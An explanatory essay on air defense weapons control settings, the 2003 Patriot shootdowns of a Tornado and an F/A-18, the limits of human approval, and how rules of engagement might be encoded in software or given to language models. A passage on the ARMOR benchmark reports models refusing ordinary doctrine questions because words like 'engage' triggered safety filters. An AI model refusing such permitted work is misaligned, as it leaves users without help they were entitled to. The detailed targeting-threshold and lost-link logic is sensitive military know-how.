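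Fighters now shoot down many drones with laser-guided rockets, and people make the engagement decisions. The crew typically uses radar to point a camera pod at the drone, identifies it visually, keeps a laser on it and fires. Rockets cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and missiles cost half a million or more. Gunfire is far cheaper, but the pilot risks colliding with the drone or flying through its explosion.

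In a December 2026 opinion article, *Give Fighter Aircraft Automatic Gun Engagement Software To Shoot Down Drones*, Rogoway (2026), the editor of a defense news site, proposes letting fighter aircraft carry out gun attacks automatically. The proposal is not a weapons program. Rogoway suggests a few preset attack profiles for use against drones and cruise missiles that fly steadily and do not maneuver. The pilot would lock the sensors onto a target and select a profile suited to the weather and to what is on the ground below. The computer would then fly the attack and fire the gun, and the pilot could abort at any time. Rogoway argues that modern fighters already have the necessary sensors and need only the software.

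Under the proposal, the pilot must still approve the target, but the fighter then fires unless the pilot stops it. The pilot could have time to do so. If, to use invented figures, the fighter locks on at 3 kilometers, closes at 100 meters per second and fires at 1 kilometer, the pilot has 20 seconds to call off the attack. Once the gun fires, nobody can recall the shells, which can travel for miles and explode on the ground. The proposal would be weaker on identification. Rogoway sees an advantage in radar guiding the attack when the pilot cannot see the target, but camera pods work poorly in bad weather, so in cloud a pilot might have to approve an attack on an aircraft that nobody has seen.

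## Does each step remove a human check?

A pilot who approves an attack on an unseen aircraft has consented to it but had little evidence to judge. Whether a step toward readiness removes a human check therefore depends on who must still act before the shot and what that person knows. The table shows only who must act after each step, with the other settings unchanged.

| Step | Permitted targets | Expectations | Approval | Check lost on paper |
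|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons tight to weapons free | Adds every unidentified track | Unchanged | Unchanged | Nobody has to find grounds for calling the track hostile |
| Yellow to red | Unchanged | The crew expects an attack now | Unchanged | None |
| Centralized to decentralized | Unchanged | Unchanged | Moves from headquarters to the unit | Headquarters' consent becomes a veto |
| Semi-automatic to automatic | Unchanged | Unchanged | Nobody has to approve the launch | The operator's consent becomes a veto |

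Only the step to automatic lets the system launch a missile without a person deciding to fire it. Decentralized control moves the decision to someone who probably knows less about the wider air picture.

### Which steps tighten the coupling

The step to automatic clearly tightens coupling in Perrow's sense, because it removes a pause that could last as long as the operator needed. Decentralized control removes the wait for headquarters, but a crew can use the time saved to check the track again, so the engagement need not speed up. Under weapons free, a crew can still wait for better identification but no longer has to. A red warning can loosen coupling by putting people at their posts before the first echo appears, or tighten it by flooding the network with reports, as the Canadian team suspected in the loss of flight 752.

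So only some steps tighten coupling on their own, but the effect of one setting can depend on another. For an unidentified track, the table gives the deliberate human acts needed before a Patriot battery fires. The battery has the 1987 controls and is under decentralized control, and its operators label tracks by hand.

| | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons tight** | Two: label the track hostile, press "engage" | One: label the track hostile |
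| **Weapons free** | One: press "engage" | None |

Suppose an officer orders weapons free, reasoning that an operator must still approve each launch. An hour later, a second officer, unaware of the change, switches the battery to automatic, reasoning that it can fire only at tracks that someone has labeled hostile. Either change alone would have left one human check in place. Together they let the battery fire at an unidentified aircraft without anyone approving the shot. Perrow would call this interactive complexity, because nobody planned the combination that created the danger. In 2003, a different combination of settings led to the death of an American pilot.

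### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). It summarizes an inquiry that had access to the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses.

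The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent toward Ali Al Salem air base, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 17,900 feet.

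The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's encrypted transponder before the flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to use their procedure for flying with a dead transponder. At the battery, nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Ministry of Defence counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would have helped only if Mode 1 had still worked after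 the power failure.

Other evidence could have identified the aircraft. It was one of a pair and following the published speeds and heights for returning to the base. The other Tornado's transponder was working, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

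The Cove reports that the battery was under weapons tight, and the software's label was enough to make the track a permitted target. The self-defense rules also allowed the shot, as they would have under weapons hold. The inquiry found that the crew had followed those rules, but that the rules were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, also concluded that the crew had acted within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

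The crew had about one minute to decide, which was enough time to question whether the track was a missile, but they had almost no information that could have given them a reason to. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify the track. But waiting is hard for people who believe a missile is coming at them, and it might have killed them if the missile had been real.

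### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to restore a human check, apparently because they wanted a second look before each shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how batteries switched their launchers to standby but left the engagement mode on automatic. A battery could then select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April a Patriot system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

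The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, but a U.S. Navy F/A-18 was flying nearby. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot.

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic** | No launch | Launches if an operator presses "engage" |
| **Automatic** | No launch | Launches unless someone stops it |

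The system could fire without an operator's approval only if it was in automatic mode and its launchers were ready. It was already in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ordered out of standby, nothing more was needed for it to fire. American doctrine separates permission to prepare an engagement from permission to fire, but here the order to ready the launchers gave both. The tactical director either did not know the system was in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

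An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered this unfair and a product of hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an aircraft.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's fire, then barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defense. This gave friendly pilots a strong safeguard, but ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get that approval. In Hawley's view, the order took Patriot out of the fight, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to engage.

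The Army later found a better way to block automatic launches, which Hawley described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). A feature called Weapon Safe requires the operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Launchers don't have to be on standby to prevent automatic launches, so commanders can order them readied without also allowing them to fire automatically.

### Who or what fired

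Published accounts disagree about whether people or machines fired in 2003, partly because of the word "autonomous". The Ministry of Defence used it to describe a battery whose communications equipment had not arrived. Flight International (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which readers could easily take to mean that the computer was in charge. Even the current doctrinal sense of the word does not quite fit, because the battery still had a radio relay to headquarters.

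The British inquiry does not say which engagement mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in. It says the crew launched the missile, and it considers what would have happened if they had delayed firing. Both passages describe people deciding to fire, as they would in semi-automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", but it was describing the system's use in the war as a whole.

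The mode may also have depended on the type of target. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode" in both wars against Iraq. A battery in that mode for ballistic missiles could still have waited for a person before firing at an anti-radiation missile. The mode is less in doubt for the F/A-18, because Hawley states that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

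| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system reported | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Source of the error | Broad criteria and no IFF reply | False track from radar interference |
| Engagement mode | Not named; the evidence points to semi-automatic | Automatic for ballistic missiles |
| Last human act before launch | A decision to fire | An order to ready the launchers |

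In one account mentioned earlier, operators kept the final decision in both shootdowns, while Bertuccelli reports a belief that both happened in automatic mode. Each account is probably right about one of the two aircraft.

Returning every setting to its more cautious position might not have saved the Tornado's crew, because the battery was already under weapons tight and people made the decision to fire. Semi-automatic mode would have given someone a chance to save the F/A-18, but that person would have been looking at the same false track.

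### Two in eleven

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were fratricides. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent.

The danger looks much smaller when measured against flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and one aircraft was lost to Patriot for every 20,500. That rate helps a pilot judge the risk of the next flight, but an officer deciding whether to trust a hostile label should give more weight to the 2 in 11, because by then the system has already picked out the track as a target.

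Errors of this kind were likely to occur somewhere, because about 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It concluded that a largely automatic protocol, which would be needed against heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It recommended more operator control and more protection for friendly aircraft, such as safe return corridors.

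Patriot crews were also at risk from friendly aircraft. On 25 March, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16, and the F-16 fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt, according to Bertuccelli.

### When consent becomes a habit

Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defense center, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the two shootdowns had happened. He described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

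Hawley concluded that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Sheridan that helps explain why. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, as Patriot does in semi-automatic mode. At level 6, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion, much as Patriot does in automatic mode. If an operator approves everything, the two levels produce the same shots, apart from a short delay.

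Patriot crews had been taught to approve the system's recommendations. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but training did not cover this. The Army's own board of inquiry criticized units for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. The Army had also cut training and put less experienced people on the crews after the 1991 war, when many considered Patriot a triumph. The Ministry of Defence judged the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

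Hawley's team worked backward from two failures and did not compare those crews with others that had refused a bad recommendation. The same habit of trust accompanied nine successful engagements, so the people who had it would not have seen it as a fault. The conclusion is more convincing because Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, long before either shootdown, and because similar incidents continued in tests of upgraded Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

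More training might not be enough. The Army now tells trainees that the system can be wrong and teaches them how to question its labels, but Hawley thinks that crews still move on to other jobs before they become truly proficient. He also says that reliable human supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation." If he is right, a commander who orders semi-automatic mode can be sure that there will be a pause before each launch, but not that the crew will use it to think carefully about whether to fire.

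### Kuwait and Hormuz

Two friendly fire incidents in the 2026 war with Iran also involved American aircraft, and the public evidence so far points more to human error than to automatic fire. On 1 March, Washington time, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) calls the shootdown a mistake, gives no further cause, and describes the incident as under investigation.

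"Air defenses" can mean fighters as well as ground batteries. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with initial reports, attributed all three losses to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18. TWZ (2026), a defense news site, could not confirm the Journal's report but said the damage to one of the F-15Es is consistent with an attack by another aircraft. Binnie (2026) noted in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* that the report was still uncorroborated in June. Three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots claimed that their low-level raid on an American camp had confused the Kuwaitis, though Iran had an obvious interest in taking credit.

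If the Journal's sources are right, a pilot approved an attack on a friendly aircraft three times. Separate approvals would then have given little protection, probably because the pilot based them all on the same belief about who was in the sky.

On 4 December, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, CENTCOM gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The full investigation is continuing, and it is not clear whether anything hit the F-16 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). "Incorrect targeting" could refer to a crew's decision, a bad track or a missile that locked onto the wrong aircraft. Until investigators establish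 which, the incident is weak evidence about human checks.

Real attacks had taken place during or shortly before both incidents, as they had when the USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024. The people involved were right to expect enemies. Neither incident shows whether people or machines make more mistakes, because that comparison would also require a count of the engagements each got right.

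### Independent and shared failure

Adding people to the firing sequence helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two officers each miss 10 percent of wrong hostile labels. If their failures are independent, both will miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent, of those labels. If both rely on the same wrong track and have nothing to compare it with, the second officer misses everything the first one missed, and together they still miss 10 percent.

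Most real arrangements probably fall between these two cases. In another invented example, there are 1,000 wrong labels, and every officer misses 50 of them because of a shared fault. Each officer also misses 50 of the other 950, independently of the others. One officer still misses 100, or 10 percent. Two officers both miss the 50 shared errors and about 3 more.

| Number of checks | Misses independent | Half of misses shared | All misses shared |
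|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

A third officer cuts the remaining errors by nine-tenths if the officers' failures are independent, but catches almost none of those errors if half the failures are shared. A commander would do better to give one of the officers a different source of information.

The Tornado's broken transponder caused two apparent checks to fail. The software counted the missing reply as evidence of a missile, and when the crew queried the aircraft, the silence seemed to confirm the software's label. The crew had no backup way to identify the aircraft, as McCarthy points out in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A data link could have given them the return route and the second Tornado's IFF replies, neither of which depended on the broken transponder. A short wait could also have helped, because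 the changing flight path would have been new evidence.

The second check that commanders introduced after the Tornado was shot down had the same weakness. Someone had to order a launcher back to ready, but that person could still be looking at a false track. Semi-automatic mode would have made the tactical director's order safe, but an operator who saw only a ballistic missile on the screen might well have pressed "engage".

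### Is the operator's role nominal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defense has in some situations become effectively meaningless. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defense systems and studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. In their view, the systems are too fast and the tasks too complex for operators to deliberate. Over decades, many small transfers of tasks to machines have reduced people to "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

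Bode and Watts worry that militaries have come to regard this as an appropriate level of human control without openly deciding that it is. Hawley supports them on this point. American rules required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody clearly defined it, and in his experience officials could consider little more than "a warm body" at the console enough to meet the requirement.

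Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control besides the ability to abort an attack. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to scrutinize the machine's decisions. The Tornado case strongly supports their position. The crew could have refused to fire, and their decision would have satisfied a requirement that a person approve each shot. But their training had not prepared them for false alarms, they could not see the wider air picture, and the Army had taught them to trust the label.

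Bode and Watts's evidence is less useful for judging how often operators succeed. They chose the four systems they studied in detail because those systems had been involved in disasters. When an operator refuses a bad shot, there is no wreckage to investigate and usually no public report.

People on the other side of the dispute look for human judgment earlier in the process. Horowitz (2025) worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on these weapons in 2023. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he points out that the policy requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force but does not require a human in the loop. He argues that with Phalanx, a commander exercises judgment by authorizing the gun's use to protect the ship, and an operator does so by switching it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can handle.

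On this view, critics ask for continuous supervision that even ordinary weapons do not have. Nobody supervises an unguided shell after firing it, yet people still hold the person who fired it responsible. Choosing a mode can also be a better decision than approving a shot. A captain who decides in the afternoon whether to allow automatic fire that night has time to study the intelligence and the flight schedules, while an operator with five seconds to approve a shot does not. Commanders can also revise the choice as conditions change because, as Robert Work points out, Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control. Even Hawley accepts that a large ballistic missile attack could overwhelm operators who tried to control every engagement.

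The way the Army used Patriot in 2003 would have failed a strict application of this standard. Someone chose a largely automatic protocol for a sky with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, and someone left in place criteria for identifying missiles that were far too broad for Iraq. Better choices of modes and limits might have saved both aircraft without requiring anything more of the operators.

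The F/A-18 shootdown also shows two weaknesses in relying on that earlier judgment. First, the tactical director gave an order without knowing or remembering what mode the batteries were in, so whatever thought had gone into choosing the mode did not help at launch. Second, a commander approves automatic fire for a category of target, but the system may apply that approval to something else, as when it fired at a Navy pilot under an approval meant for ballistic missiles.

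How much either side can reasonably ask of an operator depends on the time available. The invented missile in the earlier example leaves a person 5.5 seconds, so the choice of mode may be the last careful decision anyone can make, and requiring a button press would add little. In the Tornado case, the battery faced a single track, and the decision that killed the aircraft's crew took up to a minute. The Army could have given those operators a real check by letting the battery fire only at ballistic missiles until the communications equipment arrived, although this would have left the battery exposed to a real anti-radiation missile.

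## Writing the settings as instructions for machines

A crew can carry out an order such as "fire only at ballistic missiles" because its members know what the commander wants and can ask about unclear cases. Before software can carry out the same order, someone must define a ballistic missile, set start and end times, and decide what to do when the evidence conflicts. Programmers can write these instructions as a state machine, which lists a system's possible states and the events that move it from one to another.

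### A state machine for hold, tight and free

The doctrine for weapons control status fills in some of the list and leaves the rest to people's judgment.

| Item | What American doctrine settles | What a programmer still has to be told |
|---|---|---|
| States | Hold, tight and free | Which one applies before any order arrives (on the 1987 Patriot, tight) |
| Who may order a change | The area air defense commander and any delegates | Who the delegates are right now, and whether they may loosen as well as tighten |
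| Authentication | Nothing in the definitions | What makes an order valid |
| Weapons, targets and airspace | An order may be limited to any of these | How to treat a track near a boundary |
| Period | An order applies to a particular time | Which status follows when the order runs out |
| Conflicting orders | Nothing in the definitions | Which order wins |
| Lost link | A crewed unit keeps the last status and its commander takes over | What a launcher without a crew does |

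A programmer might fill the gaps with these invented rules:

1. The system starts in weapons hold, and hold applies to any track that no current order covers.
2. The system accepts an order only if the message carries a valid code and the sender is on the current list of people who may set the status there.
3. Every order names a status, the weapons, target types and airspace it covers, and a start and an end time.
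4. If several orders cover a track, the strictest one applies.
5. If no valid message arrives for 30 seconds, the system treats the link as lost and follows a separate rule.

Rule 4 makes some ordinary orders useless, although it looks safe. Suppose the area commander has ordered weapons tight for all aircraft. At 02:00 a sector commander, who has the authority, orders weapons free for drones below 300 meters. Under this rule the new order has no effect, because tight is stricter. At 03:10 friendly helicopters are approaching, and the area commander orders hold for everything. A crew would understand both changes, but how software handles them depends on its rule for conflicting orders.

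| Rule for conflicts | Does the 02:00 order free the crew to fire on low drones? | Does the 03:10 order stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest order wins | No | Yes |
| Higher commander wins | No | Yes |
| Most specific order wins | Yes | No |
| Latest order wins | Yes | Yes |

"Latest order wins" gives the intended result here, but it fails if the area commander renews the routine tight order at 03:00 and accidentally cancels the drone exception. It also fails if a delayed message arrives out of sequence, unless the software compares the orders' issue times. Requiring each order to name the orders it replaces would be more reliable, but it would give a busy headquarters more to get right.

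The order of the exceptions can matter too. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a general rule language for autonomous systems, in which the software reads exceptions from top to bottom and the last one takes priority. In that language, "tight, unless the track is a low drone, then free, unless it is in the return corridor, then hold" protects a low drone in the corridor. If the writer swaps the two exceptions, the same drone becomes a target.

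Some contradictions come from the people or models choosing the settings. In an example game from *Human vs. Machine* (2024), players simulated by the language model GPT-4 chose both "Hold fire unless fired upon" and "Hold fire without approval from President". These orders conflict if an enemy fires and the President cannot be reached, because the first permits returning fire and the second forbids it.

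Authentication can fail by accepting a forged order or by rejecting a genuine one. An enemy could forge a hold order to switch off the defense, or a free order to endanger friendly pilots. A unit with out-of-date codes would reject a genuine hold order, much as a transponder with out-of-date codes ignores a genuine query.

Boundaries cause trouble because sensors are imprecise. If a radar measures height to within 50 meters, a drone flying steadily at 290 meters may appear alternately above and below a 300-meter limit. The software would keep granting and withdrawing permission to fire at the same drone.

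### Turning words into thresholds

Weapons tight permits fire at a track "identified as hostile". Identification software may produce a probability instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the number that counts as an identification. Let p be the probability that the track is an enemy, L the harm of letting an enemy through and F the harm of shooting a friend. Holding fire costs p × L on average, and shooting costs (1 − p) × F. Shooting is therefore the better choice when

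p > F ÷ (F + L)

| Harm of shooting a friend, compared with letting an enemy through | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One quarter as bad | 20% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 90% |
| 99 times as bad | 99% |

The doctrinal definition gives no number. A commander who has to enter one is openly stating how many friendly aircraft they would accept losing for the sake of the defense. For example, among tracks that score exactly 90 percent, one in ten is a friend.

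That holds only if the software's probabilities are right for where the unit is fighting. Suppose developers tuned it where one track in ten was an enemy. A score of 90 percent then means that the evidence raised the odds of an enemy from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Where only one track in 1,000 is an enemy, the same evidence gives odds of 81:999, a probability of about 7.5 percent. Unless someone updates the software, it will still report 90 percent and count the track as hostile.

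Repeated checking adds another source of error, because software can recalculate every second, whereas a person may label a track once. If a friendly aircraft has a 0.1 percent chance each second of briefly scoring above the threshold, and each second is independent, the chance that it does so within five minutes is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. Real scores change more slowly than this assumes, so the true figure would be lower. The software could require ten consecutive seconds above the threshold, but the fast missile in the earlier example left only 5.5 seconds for any check.

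Weapons free is harder to translate because "not positively identified as friendly" describes a lack of evidence. If the software requires 90 percent certainty to call a track friendly, under weapons free it may fire at an aircraft it rates as 85 percent likely to be friendly.

The evidence may also be missing because the battery's own equipment is broken. Software that stores an IFF result as "reply" or "no reply" cannot distinguish a silent aircraft from a query that never went out. In the earlier example, free exposed 22 of 1,000 friendly aircraft to fire, but it would expose all 1,000 if the battery's IFF equipment failed and nothing else identified friends. A safer program would record a third result, "unable to ask", and return to tight whenever it appeared. The program might still miss a subtler fault, such as the missing Mode 1 codes at the Patriot battery in 2003.

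Hostile intent, the threat of imminent force, is harder to write as a fixed rule than either of these. A programmer can substitute a speed, a heading and a distance, but the rule will cover any aircraft that flies that way, as Patriot's missile criteria covered the Tornado. Extra conditions would spare more friendly aircraft but miss more attackers. An enemy who learned the rule could also avoid it more easily.

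The self-defense exception also assumes that a crew is at risk. If an uncrewed launcher waits too long to fire, only equipment may be lost, so a commander could reasonably remove the exception for it. Weapons hold would then mean that the launcher never fires without an order, while neighboring crewed units under the same setting could still fire in self-defense.

### When the link fails

When a crewed battery loses contact, it keeps its last status and its commander decides what to do. An uncrewed launcher can also keep its last status, but it has no commander on the spot to judge whether that status still makes sense.

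Designers have three obvious defaults for a launcher that loses its link. It can stop firing until the link returns, fall back to hold and fire only in self-defense, or keep following its last order. In another invented example, a launcher goes through 100 link failures of one hour each, during which 40 enemy and 1,000 friendly aircraft come within range. Its software identifies them at the same rates as in the earlier example. Of the aircraft it labels hostile, 10 enemy aircraft and 1 friendly one appear to be attacking the launcher.

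| Default | Enemies engaged, of 40 | Friends engaged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Fall back to hold | 10 | 1 |
| Keep the last order, if it was tight | 24 | 2 |
| Keep the last order, if it was free | 40 | 22 |

Stopping when contact is lost protects every friendly pilot but lets an enemy disable the launcher by jamming it. Many uncrewed weapons already stop this way because they cannot do anything else. According to *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, most drones fall or drift off course when they lose the link to their operator. Iran's ban on firing without contact was also a stop rule, but the equipment did not enforce it, so the launcher that shot down flight 752 could still fire.

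Falling back to hold depends entirely on the self-defense criteria, which are the hardest part to write. It also leaves the launcher protecting only itself while bombers fly past toward the city it was guarding.

A launcher that keeps its last order when the link fails can keep defending, but it also keeps any mistake or outdated permission in that order. An expiry time can limit the damage. Suppose weapons free lapses into tight ten minutes after the last contact. During each one-hour failure, the launcher spends ten minutes at free and fifty at tight. If aircraft arrive evenly over the hour, it engages about 27 enemies and 5 friends in all. An enemy who discovers the interval could jam the link, wait eleven minutes and attack, but the launcher would still be operating at tight.

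The best default probably differs by target. If the software can reliably recognize ballistic missiles, keeping the last order makes sense for them, since friendly aircraft do not fly like them. Stopping or falling back to hold makes more sense for airplanes near a friendly air base.

### Attempts to encode the rules

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech are generally credited with the first attempt to build such rules into a weapon's control software. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes their "ethical governor", published in 2009, as a separate module between a weapon's decision-making software and its actions. When the software issued a command to use lethal force, the governor intercepted it, expressed the available evidence as logical statements, and checked them against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the law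 of war and the rules of engagement.

The governor can apply a rule only after something has classified the situation. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises this objection using the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An unarmed soldier may be protected and a civilian who joins the fighting may not be, so the robot has to understand what people are doing before it can apply its coded rules. An ethical governor on the Patriot battery in 2003 would have received the Tornado's track labeled as an incoming missile, checked that the rules allowed fire at such missiles, and approved the shot.

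A newer proposal relies on officers for part of that judgment. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) would write rules of engagement as clauses that software evaluates before each act, and would permit force only if the check assigned to each designated officer is positive. They leave lethal weapons to a later paper. Because every check is required, a missing answer blocks force just as a refusal would. If three officers must respond and each is reachable 95 percent of the time, all three are reachable about 86 percent of the time, so the system would block about one justified shot in seven.

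Other researchers give the rules to a language model in ordinary English. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated military checkpoint with drones, ground vehicles and robots. When a command arrives, the software compares the command's wording with a file of ten rules and gives the model the three closest matches, along with the position and condition of each device. The model returns a list of devices and commands. The same model, given a different prompt, then judges whether this plan follows the rules.

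Four small models that could run on a desktop computer without a graphics processor each received ten commands. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten and took 4.17 seconds on average, while Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest success rate and took 6.79 seconds. One command, to send everything to the east gate, broke a rule that every gate must keep at least one device. Some models sent several devices there anyway and left other gates uncovered.

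Ten successes out of ten is weak evidence, since a system that fails one time in four would still succeed ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. The design also has two weaknesses for air defense. The model receives a rule only if the rule's wording resembles the command, so an order to "engage track 14" may not bring up a rule about aircraft returning through a corridor. The judge is also the same model as the planner, so both may make the same error.

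An example in the paper shows how easily people write a rule that means the wrong thing. Under a hypothetical policy, the system checks a vehicle with at least two sensors and engages only after "confirming that it is a friendly asset". The policy was presumably meant to make the system check whether the vehicle was friendly, but software that followed the wording literally would engage only friendly vehicles.

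Language models can correctly answer most test questions about written doctrine. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions with three options each, in 12 categories that include weapons control status. The questions on rules of engagement come from a Marine Corps training text. Average scores ranged from 81 percent for the small Mistral 7B to 95 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A few models refused some questions about weapons control status, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their safety filters. If a model controlled a launcher, a refusal like that would act as an unplanned order to hold.

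Most of those models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But each question supplies the facts. As Johns and colleagues acknowledge, the test leaves out uncertain sensors, deception and disrupted communications, the conditions in which a crew most needs to know what its status allows.

Models score lower when they have to notice that a rule applies. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The models had to recommend a course of action, and some scenarios contained a legal constraint, such as a protected building beside a military target. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 percent of cases, while small models of the kind that might run on field equipment complied in only 31 to 39 percent. Most violations occurred because the model had not recognized the constraint,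 the same problem critics raised about the ethical governor. Reasoning step by step before answering reduced violations but takes time, and a short-range air defense weapon may have only seconds.

Acting over several turns may be harder still. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations with three now-outdated models, including GPT-4o. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. GPT-4o was also one of the two best models on the multiple-choice test. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a high score on the written rules poorly predicts whether a model will follow them when choosing targets.

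### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on such systems, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment but does not define them. The United States deliberately avoids the phrase "human control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes an American delegation's explanation that an operator who reflexively approves every recommended strike has control but exercises little judgment, and that people can also put their judgment into effect through automation.

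The directive is more specific about limits, requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. This requirement supports putting an end time and a boundary in every order, as rule 3 of the invented specification does, but the directive leaves the specific values to the people who use the weapon.

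The directive mentions lost communications only in its definition of "failure", which lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures, but no clause sets a default action for a broken link. Under the rule on time and area, a launcher that has lost its link must stop once it can no longer stay within its limits, because it cannot ask its operator for more input. While it remains within them, the directive seems to allow it to continue under its last order.

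Operators must also have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions, and an interface that shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's. On a Patriot, for example, this would presumably mean separate procedures for automatic fire and automatic identification, rather than a single off switch.

The directive's glossary includes terms used to describe state machines. An "operating state" is a variable or set of variables describing the system's status, and a "state transition matrix" describes which states can lead to which others. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the Pentagon's test office can require additional tests of each new or revised state, and changes to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. For example, if a battery has three statuses and two engagement modes for each of four target types, and a link that either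 works or does not, it has 6⁴ × 2, or 2,592, states. Testers could check them all in simulation but not in live firings, so they would have to decide which combinations are most dangerous.

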